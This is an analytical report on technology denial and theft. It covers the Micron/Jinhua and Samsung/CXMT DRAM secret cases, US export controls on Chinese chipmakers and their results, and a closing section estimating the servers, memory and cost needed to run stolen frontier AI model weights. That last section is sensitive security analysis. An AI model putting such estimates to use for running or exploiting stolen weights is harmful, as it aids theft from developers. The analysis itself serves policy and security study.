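UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to one count of trade secret theft. It paid a $60 million fine, accepted three years of probation and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. In exchange, prosecutors dropped the other charges against it, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage. UMC and Micron settled their own dispute in 2021, according to TrendForce's *Micron and Fujian Jinhua Reach Global Settlement Concerning IP Theft Lawsuits* (2023).

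Micron and Jinhua settled all their lawsuits against each other in December 2023 without publishing the terms. The Taipei Times connects the settlement to Micron's efforts to repair relations with Beijing, which had barred its chips from critical infrastructure that May. Micron therefore had a commercial reason to settle, so the agreement is little evidence of who was right.

On 27 February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua of two conspiracy charges and one charge of economic espionage after a trial without a jury in San Francisco. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reports that she concluded prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data. Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* notes that she gave her ruling orally and that the one-page written order does not explain it.

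UMC's plea establishes that someone stole Micron's secrets, but not that Jinhua knowingly took part. Jinhua's workers told Bloomberg in 2018 that their skills came from UMC. The case is still useful for studying controls on inputs because Jinhua was relying on a process that UMC had developed with stolen material, whether or not Jinhua knew this.

The acquittal came more than five years after the ban, too late to save the 2018 production plan. Jinhua still exists, and it welcomed the verdict on its website, according to Yicai Global's *JHICC Welcomes the Verdict of Being Unguilty*. Its current products and output are poorly documented. The four largest DRAM makers took about 97 per cent of world sales in the third quarter of 2026, so Jinhua and all the others shared about 3 per cent.

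### Samsung's recipe and CXMT

CXMT, based in Hefei, recruited heavily from South Korea. Jeon, a manager who had worked at Samsung for 28 years, left in 2015 to plan equipment purchases for the Chinese project. Other Samsung engineers followed, for at least twice their old pay after tax. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) relays a detailed account of Jeon's trial from the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. Some of the Koreans officially joined a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up, and CXMT's managers used the code name "Yellow Mountain" for Samsung.

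According to Jeon, CXMT's first recipe for an 18-nanometre chip was poor. Such a recipe lists the machines a factory uses, their order and their settings. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won developing its own, and in 2016 was the first company to complete one. That September, investigators say, a Samsung engineer called Park copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages before he resigned. CXMT completed its 615-step recipe quickly after he arrived and hardly changed the order of the steps afterwards.

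In 2018 CXMT spent 1.5 trillion won, about $1.4 billion at the time, on a single order for all the equipment its planned capacity required. Jeon testified that no company would do this without a recipe it knew would work, and that he was "100%" certain the recipe was Samsung's. A chipmaker cannot choose its machines until it knows what each step requires, so if Jeon is right, the theft saved CXMT research and also let it order all its equipment earlier.

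Jeon had spent his career costing equipment, so his opinion about the order deserves some weight, but he also had a reason to please the judges. He denied everything at his first trial and was sentenced to seven years in April 2026. The appeal court cut the sentence to five years after he confessed (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*).

Prosecutors also have photographs of Samsung's recipe. Investigators found them in a file on a server in 2022 while looking into a different leak, of Korean technology for deposition machines. That case involved Kim, another former Samsung manager, who had been CXMT's first head of development. An appeal court sentenced Kim to six years, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and passing on the secrets. Asia Business Daily reports that in April a court again described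 him as having unlawfully acquired Samsung's secrets and given them to a Chinese company.

In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people. Yang reports for Reuters that, according to the prosecutors, CXMT adjusted the stolen data to suit its own machines and tested the result. They also say CXMT obtained technology from SK Hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, through a supplier. VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* reports that prosecutors compared CXMT's material with Samsung's and put the match at 98.2 per cent.

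Most of the defendants say they did not know the recipe was stolen. They argue that former Samsung engineers built the process from experience and memory. Some similarity would be natural among people trained at the same company, and the 98.2 per cent figure depends on what the prosecutors chose to compare. But memory alone could hardly reproduce hundreds of settings so closely, and it would not explain the photographs. Park could clear up much of this, but he is in hiding in China, and Interpol has issued a notice for his arrest.

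Even with the recipe, experienced staff and foreign machines, CXMT took years to master the process. According to prosecutors, it reached mass production in 2023, seven years after Park copied his notes and about five years after the equipment order. CXMT had announced its first DRAM production in 2019, so seven years is how long it took to mass-produce chips with this particular process.

### CXMT in the memory shortage

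Particle News' *South Korea indicts 10 over alleged Samsung DRAM secrets* cites industry reports that CXMT's output could reach about 280,000 wafers a month in late 2025. The figure is rough because Particle News only collects other outlets' stories, but it is more than four times Jinhua's planned output.

CXMT's share of the world DRAM market has risen quickly. The market research firm Counterpoint measures it by revenue:

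| Quarter | CXMT's share |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 4% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 10% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 9% |

*Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three* (Zhang, 2026) gives the figures up to the second quarter of 2026, except the one for late 2025. The others come from *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38 per cent of the market, SK Hynix 29 and Micron 21.

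CXMT's revenue rose much faster than its market share, because AI data centres have made memory scarce and expensive. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times its level a year earlier. The whole market's revenue was nearly five times as large, so most of CXMT's growth came from an industry-wide boom. Shipments of memory grew by only about 4 per cent, and the rest of the increase came from higher prices.

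At these prices even an inefficient factory can be very profitable. CXMT's gross margin in the quarter was 89.5 per cent, so the chips cost about a tenth of their selling price to make. If they had cost four times as much, the margin would still have been 58 per cent. East Germany's megabit chip could not have made a profit at Western prices, but a DRAM maker in 2026 could be profitable even with quite a low yield. CXMT's profits are therefore weak evidence that it makes chips as well as its rivals do.

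In September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on its fifth-generation process, and its marketing chief told reporters that the company was "on par" with the most advanced producers. Evertiq's *China’s CXMT says 5th-gen DRAM platform enters mass production* (2026) repeats the claim from Reuters and notes that American export controls had restricted China's access to advanced equipment. Counterpoint still expects the Korean firms to stay ahead in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM used with AI accelerators, and thinks CXMT's share could slip further as the Korean firms sell more of it.

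CXMT now has plenty of money to spend on catching up. It sold shares in Shanghai in July 2026. In September it announced investments of 34.9 billion yuan, of which 24.1 billion will go to research and the rest to a second plant for testing wafers, according to *창신테크놀로지, 349억위안 투자로 D램 승부수* (김, 2026).

### How much the equipment explains

In November 2018 most market watchers expected both CXMT and Jinhua to be forced out of the market, according to two Samsung Securities analysts quoted by Bloomberg. The analysts worked for an affiliate of the two firms' largest rival, but they had visited Jinhua and other chipmakers. Their note suggests that before the ban it was not obvious that CXMT would do much better than Jinhua.

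| | Fujian Jinhua | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the process | UMC, using some Micron files | Former Samsung staff and, prosecutors say, Samsung's recipe |
| Generation | 32 nanometres | 18 nanometres |
| Equipment | Pilot line only when the ban began | Ordered in bulk in 2018 |
| First known criminal investigation | 2017 | 2022 |
| Monthly output | 5,000 wafers in 2018, with 60,000 planned | Perhaps 280,000 in late 2025 |

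Timing was probably the most important difference after access to equipment. CXMT placed its bulk order in 2018, the year Jinhua lost its suppliers and about four years before the United States introduced general controls on advanced chipmaking tools in October 2022. Korean investigators did not discover the Samsung leak until 2022. If they had found it in 2018, the American government might have treated CXMT as it treated Jinhua.

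Jinhua had contracted out its research to UMC and lost its designers when UMC withdrew, while CXMT employed its engineers directly. In 2019 CXMT also gained a lawful source of technology by licensing DRAM patents that had once belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. The licence gave CXMT some protection against patent lawsuits, but no defence for using Samsung's secrets.

Jinhua's older process would also have been a handicap. Its chips would have earned less per wafer than CXMT's, and a plant that opened in 2019 would have had to stay in business until the boom. With full access to equipment, Jinhua might have become a small, subsidised maker of cheap memory, a lesser achievement than CXMT's.

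The effect of legal pressure is harder to separate from that of the ban. An American official told the Financial Times that fear of prosecution was driving the Taiwanese engineers away, and the criminal charges became public within days of the Entity List decision. But for twenty months, neither the earlier raids on UMC nor Micron's lawsuit had stopped Jinhua from installing machines and producing wafers. Production was in danger within about three months of the ban. The loss of equipment, materials and service was therefore probably the main cause, and the departure of UMC's engineers made that loss much harder to work around.

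Jinhua planned to start full production around early 2019, which gives an unusually clear date from which to measure the delay. CXMT's experience suggests that this plan was optimistic, so a slip of two or three years would not have been surprising even without the ban. If Jinhua has still not reached 60,000 wafers a month, the ban has delayed it by at least four years, and the delay is still growing. Its small market share does not show whether it has reached that level. CXMT earned about 5 per cent of world revenue in late 2025 with perhaps 280,000 wafers a month, so 60,000 wafers of an older kind would probably bring in 1 per cent or less.

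China as a whole lost much less than Jinhua did. With Jinhua crippled, CXMT had one fewer rival for government money and a limited pool of engineers. In 2026 American lawmakers proposed the MATCH Act, which would name China's leading memory makers as restricted entities and press allies to apply the same controls. Under such a ban, CXMT would still need spare parts and service for its foreign machines, but it would already have large factories running and plenty of money for replacements.

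## 1990s to 2026: whether denied states fell behind or built their own

A 2018 ban crippled Fujian Jinhua by cutting off the machines it needed for full production, but it ended up helping other Chinese companies. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reported that Jinhua's factory had become a key base where Chinese toolmakers test new equipment on a real production line. Some analysts think such bans set a rival back by years, while others think they guarantee the rival's own suppliers a market and give its government a reason to fund them.

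### Who loses sales and who gains customers

A chipmaker that can buy from anyone usually buys the best machine. A new local toolmaker then sells few machines and gets little of the feedback it needs from a chipmaker running them in a factory for months. An export ban forces the chipmaker to accept a worse local machine and help improve it, while the foreign supplier loses money it could have spent on its next model.

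But a guaranteed market does little for a toolmaker that can't yet make a usable machine. Chipmakers with poor equipment also earn less, so they have less to spend on local tools. Meanwhile, the foreign supplier keeps selling to everyone else and improving its machines.

Suppose a chip industry with free access to imports grows by 10 per cent a year from an output of 100. A ban cuts its output to 40, but the industry then grows faster than before because local suppliers are learning.

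| Years after the ban | Open trade | Ban, then 25% growth | Ban, then 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 121 | 63 | 53 |
| 5 | 161 | 122 | 80 |
| 10 | 259 | 373 | 162 |

After two years the ban looks like a success whether the industry grows at 25 or 15 per cent. The industry overtakes its open-trade path after about seven years at the faster rate and about 21 at the slower one. Even at the faster rate, its total output over the first ten years is slightly lower than it would have been with imports.

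Firms in third countries can gain more of the sales lost to export controls than the denied country's own firms do. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a complete break in the chip trade between the United States and China. In the model, American firms lost about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Chinese firms gained only $9 billion of that, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms gained $62 billion between them. Long opposes broad controls, but supporters of controls can also use the result, since it suggests that a ban by one country mainly moves business to its allies unless they join in. European and Japanese exports of chipmaking equipment rose after the United States restricted its own.

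Two papers from the American think tank CSIS differ on whether lost sales weaken the country that imposes the ban. *Collateral Damage* warns that the controls may undercut American innovation, while *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no impact so far. The AI boom may have replaced much of the revenue that American firms lost in China, in which case the effect of those lost sales would become clear only when the boom ends.

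### Three earlier refusals

In 1991 India agreed to buy cryogenic rocket engines from Russia, along with the technology to make them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, which lets a rocket carry heavier satellites. The United States objected that the technology could help India build missiles, and in July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold it. Russia still sold India seven finished engines, and India first flew one in 2001. India's own engine, which has about the same thrust as the Russian one, failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded in January 2014.

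The refusal did not cause all of India's delay of more than twenty years. The Russian engines made a domestic one less urgent, and in 1994 police arrested the head of the cryogenic project on spying charges that proved false. China needed more than 25 years to make the British Spey engine at home, even with its owner's help, so India might also have taken a long time with Russian help.

A domestic alternative appeared much sooner after the second refusal. In February 2015 the United States put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, saying they had used American chips for nuclear weapons work. This stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors and was nearly three times as fast on the standard test. On another test, which depends more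 on fetching data from memory, it was slower than Tianhe-2.

Chinese engineers needed more than sixteen months to design and build TaihuLight. They had been developing its family of processors for years, and an earlier supercomputer had used one in 2011. Tianhe-2 is a better guide to the delay because it was the machine denied chips for its upgrade. Its engineers finished the upgrade with a Chinese accelerator around the end of 2017, two to three years late.

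In the third case, Congress moved commercial satellites to the list of controlled weapons, effective March 1999, after American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. This kept American satellites and parts off Chinese rockets. The European firm Alcatel responded with satellites it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2005. China also developed its own large communications satellites. The solar panels on the first, launched in 2006, never unfolded, and the second failed after eighteen months. A third, launched for Venezuela in 2008, worked for more than eleven years.

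| Refusal | Date | Working substitute | Years | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryogenic engine technology, to India | July 1993 | January 2014 | 20 | Similar to the Russian engine |
| Intel processors, to Chinese supercomputer centres | February 2015 | June 2016 (new machine), about end of 2017 (upgrade) | 1 to 3 | Very fast at arithmetic, slow at fetching data |
| Satellites and their parts, to China | March 1999 | 2005 (European), 2008 (Chinese) | 6 to 9 | European nearly equal, early Chinese ones unreliable |

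Much of the difference came from how far each country had got before the refusal. China already had a processor programme in 2015, whereas India had little experience with large cryogenic engines in 1993. India and China could also keep launching in the meantime with Russian engines or European satellites. The supercomputer designers needed to replace only Intel's design, because the world's chip factories could still buy the machines for making processors.

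### How Chinese firms responded

The best-designed study of the effect on firms concerns a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. Officials first chose 77 product categories and then dropped 18, which gives economists a comparison group. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that firms exposed to the rule sharply cut their imports of the restricted goods. Their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent, their patenting by 41.3 per cent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 per cent. Patenting in related technologies rose by 65.1 per cent.

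The comparison isn't perfect, because officials chose which goods to drop partly by military relevance and by the American share of exports. More importantly, a firm that has to reinvent something it used to buy will also spend more on research and file more patents, so these increases are compatible with a long delay.

Studies of the Entity List disagree. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listed manufacturers raised their research intensity by 16.58 per cent in the following year, partly because of government subsidies. Research intensity is usually research spending divided by sales, so it can also rise when sales fall. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers 2017 to 2022, finds more research and more patent applications, mostly in firms facing strong competition and high production costs.

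Cao, De Nicola and colleagues, in *Technological Decoupling?*, found the opposite for patents, which fell in both number and quality. The fall came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and firms that already had many patents were less affected. The results may differ partly because the 2007 rule mainly took away goods, which a firm could try to replace, while the Entity List also cut some firms off from the colleagues they were learning from. That would fit Collins's finding that laser builders learned from people who had already built a laser.

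Patents are also a doubtful measure of invention when trade is changing. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that after American restrictions, Chinese patent applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40 per cent relative to a comparison group. The paper suggests that Chinese firms lost interest in filing abroad because their American market was shrinking, so the fall is poor evidence of how much they were inventing.

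Chinese suppliers of listed firms expanded and became more profitable, while American suppliers' profits fell, which is closer to what critics of the controls predict. But none of these studies measures whether the replacements were as good as the imports. Engineers can check this for chipmaking by taking the chips apart.

### What China could still buy

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chipmaking tools to all of China, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023. In December 2024 it listed another 140 organisations and extended its rules to many foreign-made tools that contain chips produced with American technology (Friedman, O'Casey and Xing, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*).

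These rules still let China buy a great deal of chipmaking equipment. In an April 2026 report, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese customers had spent $38 billion in 2024 on the products and services of major foreign toolmakers. China's share of ASML's sales of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet (EUV), rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. Many tools are off limits only to listed Chinese chipmakers, so unlisted factories can buy them. Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, was not listed even though it was preparing a production line for advanced chips.

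The committee also describes how hard it is to control a machine after delivery. American officials need Chinese permission to check where a machine is, which can take months. Chinese factories have improved older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers. Jinhua lost its suppliers' engineers within days and had only a pilot line to keep running, while SMIC had years to stock up and find other help.

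The committee wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would extend the controls on important tools to all of China and restrict servicing. It mainly argues that early, countrywide denial worked for EUV machines. Its evidence for this is good, since the Dutch refusal of 2019 kept SMIC from getting its first EUV machine. The case for denying the older machines is weaker, because Chinese firms are closer to making their own and already have large stocks.

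### Fine lines from older machines

DUV machines print using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Even the best of them, called immersion machines because they shine the light through water, cannot print lines much less than 80 nanometres apart in one exposure. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer patterns directly.

SMIC gets round this by making several lines from each one it prints. The factory prints a set of guide lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the guides, which leaves two lines for each original. Repeating the process gives four. Engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone chip made with N+3, SMIC's most advanced process, and inferred that SMIC had printed guides 128 nanometres apart to produce transistor parts 32 nanometres apart (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch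 Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). Each round of doubling adds steps that can go wrong, and the later patterns still have to line up with the earlier ones.

| Process | Transistors per square millimetre | Uses EUV | In use from |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 million | Yes | 2020 |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 million | No | 2025 |
| SMIC N+4 (estimate) | 138 million | No | Perhaps 2028 |
| TSMC N3P | 224 million | Yes | 2024 |

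SMIC has therefore matched, without EUV, a process that TSMC introduced about five years earlier. Ahmad and Wagner found that working without EUV made production more expensive and complex. The Huawei chip performs like the chips in leading Android phones from three years earlier. Its fastest core uses 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more work using one watt. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's design, so the gap overstates SMIC's disadvantage.

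SMIC does not publish its yield. An analyst at TechInsights, another firm that takes chips apart, told readers to expect "significant yield challenges" with N+3, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC, according to Epoch AI, a research group. The 2026 model relies more on SMIC and uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason for the smaller pieces. If there were 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, which is only an assumption, the simple formula used above for East Germany's memory chip would give a yield of 26 per cent for the larger pieces and 45 per cent for the smaller ones.

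### SMIC's output and its captive customers

Estimates of how many advanced chips China makes differ by more than a factor of two. Nikkei Asia's sources put output at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably a month, in early 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. SemiAnalysis had forecast that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Part of the difference may be that SemiAnalysis forecast capacity, while Nikkei Asia's sources described output. Nikkei Asia's figure probably reflects actual supply better, since one of its sources said the main problem was still the quality and quantity of output.

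The shortage leaves Chinese chip designers competing for SMIC's production lines. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call the shortage a more immediate constraint than design. Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's production even more in the short run. The government helps decide who gets SMIC's capacity, and Huawei gets priority.

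Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has also directed SMIC to license its two newest processes to Hua Hong. According to Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong may be making several thousand advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026. If it does, a ban aimed at SMIC alone would do less damage than it would have in 2020.

SMIC's accounts support the argument that denial creates a home market. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's revenue rose 36.1 per cent in a year and its profit almost tripled, with its factories running at 93.7 per cent of capacity. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), a report in Chinese state media, says that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.19 billion, 90.8 per cent of it from Chinese customers. *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue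 hits record* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that SMIC had 5.4 per cent of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter, just behind Samsung's 5.9 per cent.

Much of this money comes from older kinds of chip, for which China could buy nearly all the equipment it wanted. Hsiao argues in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (2026) that China still lags in lithography, precise measurement and the most advanced chips. SMIC's profits are therefore weak evidence that China is overcoming the controls, though they can pay for further attempts.

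### Chinese tools and German lenses

Foreign firms still supplied most of China's chipmaking equipment in 2024. The industry association SEMI put the country's total purchases that year at about $50 billion, so the $38 billion that went to the large foreign toolmakers was roughly three-quarters. Chinese firms supplied at most a little more than a quarter, even allowing for the services included in the $38 billion. Their share has probably grown since, because chipmakers now buy from domestic suppliers wherever they can.

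Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress in etching, deposition and cleaning, and the least in lithography. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion lithography machines in July 2026. But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

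The leading Chinese machine also depends on German lenses. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that it contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. Huawei is paying to develop such machines and urging SMIC to use them. If the lenses come from old or diverted ASML equipment, China can build only as many machines as it can find lenses for. A Chinese lens would remove that limit, but making one could take as long as making the rest of the machine.

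### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse engineering, with parts from older ASML machines, and finished in early 2025, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*. Asia Times adds that Huawei coordinates the work of thousands of engineers across many companies and institutes. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The official target for a working chip is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

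The project combines the two methods that worked best in the earlier cases, hiring people who had done the work and studying examples of the product. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and chipmakers first used its machines in mass production eighteen years later, in 2019. If the Shenzhen team makes working chips in 2030, it will have taken about five years from its prototype, but mass production will still be some way off, because a factory needs machines that run almost all day, every day.

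The most visible progress since then came from the start-up Langdao Silex, which unveiled an EUV light source in October 2026. It produces 15 watts, and the company says 90 per cent of its parts are Chinese (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's machines went into mass production with sources of about 250 watts. At 15 watts, a similar machine would take about seventeen times as long to expose each wafer.

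Langdao Silex expects to sell its source within three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, South Korean materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho, suspects the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. South Korea's chipmakers compete with China's, which may influence his view, but he also points out that China announced a less advanced lithography machine years ago and that he has yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production. It seems possible that China will have a working EUV machine in the early 2030s, but very unlikely that it will have large numbers of them before then.

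### Huawei after 2020

Huawei provides an unusually direct measure of delay because it had the best chips before it lost access to them. It was one of TSMC's largest customers, and its 2020 phone chip used TSMC's N5 process, with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. The United States cut off this supply late that year. When Huawei returned with a Chinese-made phone chip in 2023, it had to use a less dense process than in 2020, and SMIC's newer N+3 process is still about 18 per cent less dense than N5. SMIC's next process should match N5's density, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to use it in late 2028, eight years after the cutoff.

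SMIC has gained from the same ban. It took over Huawei's orders and has improved its process twice since first shipping chips of this class in 2021. It could probably have advanced faster with EUV machines, but Huawei and other Chinese designers might then have kept buying from TSMC. Denial can therefore set back a country's chip users for years while helping its chipmakers.

To cancel the delay, SMIC would have to improve faster than TSMC, as in the 25 per cent column of the earlier example, but so far it hasn't. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's best process now has about twice the density of SMIC's and expects the same ratio through 2030, more than ten years after the refusal of the first EUV machine.

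## Running stolen AI weights: the hardware one copy needs

SMIC's slow progress limits how many AI chips China can make, but a thief needs only a few to run one copy of a stolen model. Eight accelerators in one server can hold a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The server might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, while *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions.

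### The work a thief can skip

A developer trains a model by running it on a huge amount of text, divided into tokens (words or parts of words), and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the model predicts the text better. The finished weights amount to a single computer file. *Certified Safe* calls access to them "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". This is fair for someone who only wants to use the model, but the developer also has data and training code that help it build the next one.

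Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful example because its size and training are public. According to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), it has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. Training takes about six operations instead of two, because the computer also has to work out how to change each weight.

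Training: 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

Running: 2 × 32 billion = 64 billion operations per token

A server with eight accelerators that performs 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 30 years to repeat this training, not counting a developer's failed experiments and later refinements. A thief with the weights can skip all of this, much as Sinovel skipped writing its own turbine software.

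### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed theft of frontier weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. In early December 2026, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) and Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) still described such a theft as a possibility. Mehta reports that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic below Level 3 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute.

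In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distillation, which copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. The agencies alleged that since late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models to train their own. A company that had the weights could have generated this text on its own servers, so the alleged extraction is mild evidence that these companies did not have them.

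Thefts may still have happened in secret, because the owner of stolen weights still has the original file and may not notice the theft, or may decide not to announce it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers what the field should do first. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets as the most important task. The paper discloses that several of its contributors work for companies that sell AI security. The ranking is evidence of how worried specialists are, but it doesn't measure how likely a theft is.

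### Fitting the model into memory

An accelerator runs a model quickly only if the weights are in its own fast memory. The weights take up the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a trillion parameters take 1,000 GB. An Nvidia H200 accelerator has 141 GB, so eight of them hold 1,128 GB, which leaves 128 GB for the intermediate results the model stores as it processes text. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes 500 GB and fits on four H200s, though the lower precision can make its answers slightly worse.

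Most large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of many specialised parts, called experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral, an older and much smaller model that uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters per token. Mixtral needs as much arithmetic as a 13-billion-parameter model but as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter one. A thief can't save memory by loading only the experts in use, because the next token may need different ones.

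These estimates can be checked against a much larger model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and mostly 4-bit weights. If all the weights were 4-bit, the file would take 1,400 GB, but the American chipmaker AMD (2026) reports that it takes 1,561 GB because some parts use 16 bits. AMD loaded the model onto a server with eight of its MI355X accelerators, which have 309 GB of memory each. The weights and the working notes for a text of a million tokens took up 71 per cent of that memory. AMD then tested the model on 1,319 school maths problems to check that it worked, but made no claims about its speed. AMD wants to sell accelerators, but anyone with the public weights can repeat the calculation.

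The table gives the smallest number of H200s that can hold the weights alone.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | H200 accelerators | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 16 | 2,000 GB | 15 | 2 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 8 | 1,000 GB | 8 | 1 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 4 | 500 GB | 4 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | Mostly 4 | 1,561 GB | 12 | 2 |
| 10 trillion parameters (hypothetical) | 4 | 5,000 GB | 36 | 5 |

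OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so the example uses a hypothetical one. Even if one of their models had ten trillion parameters, a single copy would fit in a few server cabinets.

### How fast one copy runs

Memory speed usually limits how fast one copy can generate tokens for a single user, because the accelerators have to read all the active weights for every new token. For the example model at 8 bits, that is 32 GB per token. Eight MI355Xs can together read 64,000 GB a second, which allows at most 2,000 tokens a second, and real servers achieve only a fraction of that. Arithmetic is rarely the limit, since even one accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could in theory process more than 15,000 tokens a second at 64 billion operations per token.

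However, a server can use each reading of the weights for several requests, so one copy in memory can serve dozens or hundreds of users or AI agents at once. At a total of 5,000 tokens a second, a plausible but assumed figure, a server would produce about 430 million tokens a day.

### Servers and dollars

If each accelerator costs $30,000 to $50,000, including its share of the server, a server with eight of them costs $240,000 to $400,000. Kimi K3 would need two such servers with H200s, costing up to $800,000. A thief who had to pay smugglers double would still spend less than $1 million on the trillion-parameter example. Renting is cheaper at first. At $3 per accelerator per hour, eight accelerators cost about $210,000 a year. These prices are assumptions and change with the market, but they would have to be hundreds of times higher for the hardware cost to approach the cost of training.

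A server of this kind uses roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, about as much as ten American homes. It also needs good cooling and fast connections between the accelerators, which manufacturers build in. An ordinary office building could house one. A home computer can't replace it. 问舟 (2026) points out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that anyone may download Kimi K3's successor, but consumer graphics cards can't hold it.

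### Software and people

To run stolen weights, a thief also needs a program that connects the model's layers correctly and divides text into tokens the way the model expects. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and 93 layers, which are of two types that process earlier text differently. Moonshot AI published this design so that others could run the model, but the owner of a closed model keeps its design secret. A thief who took only the weights would have to reconstruct the design, and a mistake in one type of layer could turn the output into nonsense.

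Most of the other software is free. Engineers around the world run large models whose developers publish the weights, and many of the programs they use would also work for a stolen model with a similar design. A small, experienced team could probably run the stolen model if it had the matching code. Running a model is a common commercial skill, whereas Fujian Jinhua's memory factory needed hundreds of specialists from its partner and its equipment suppliers.

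### Moving a model to Huawei's chips

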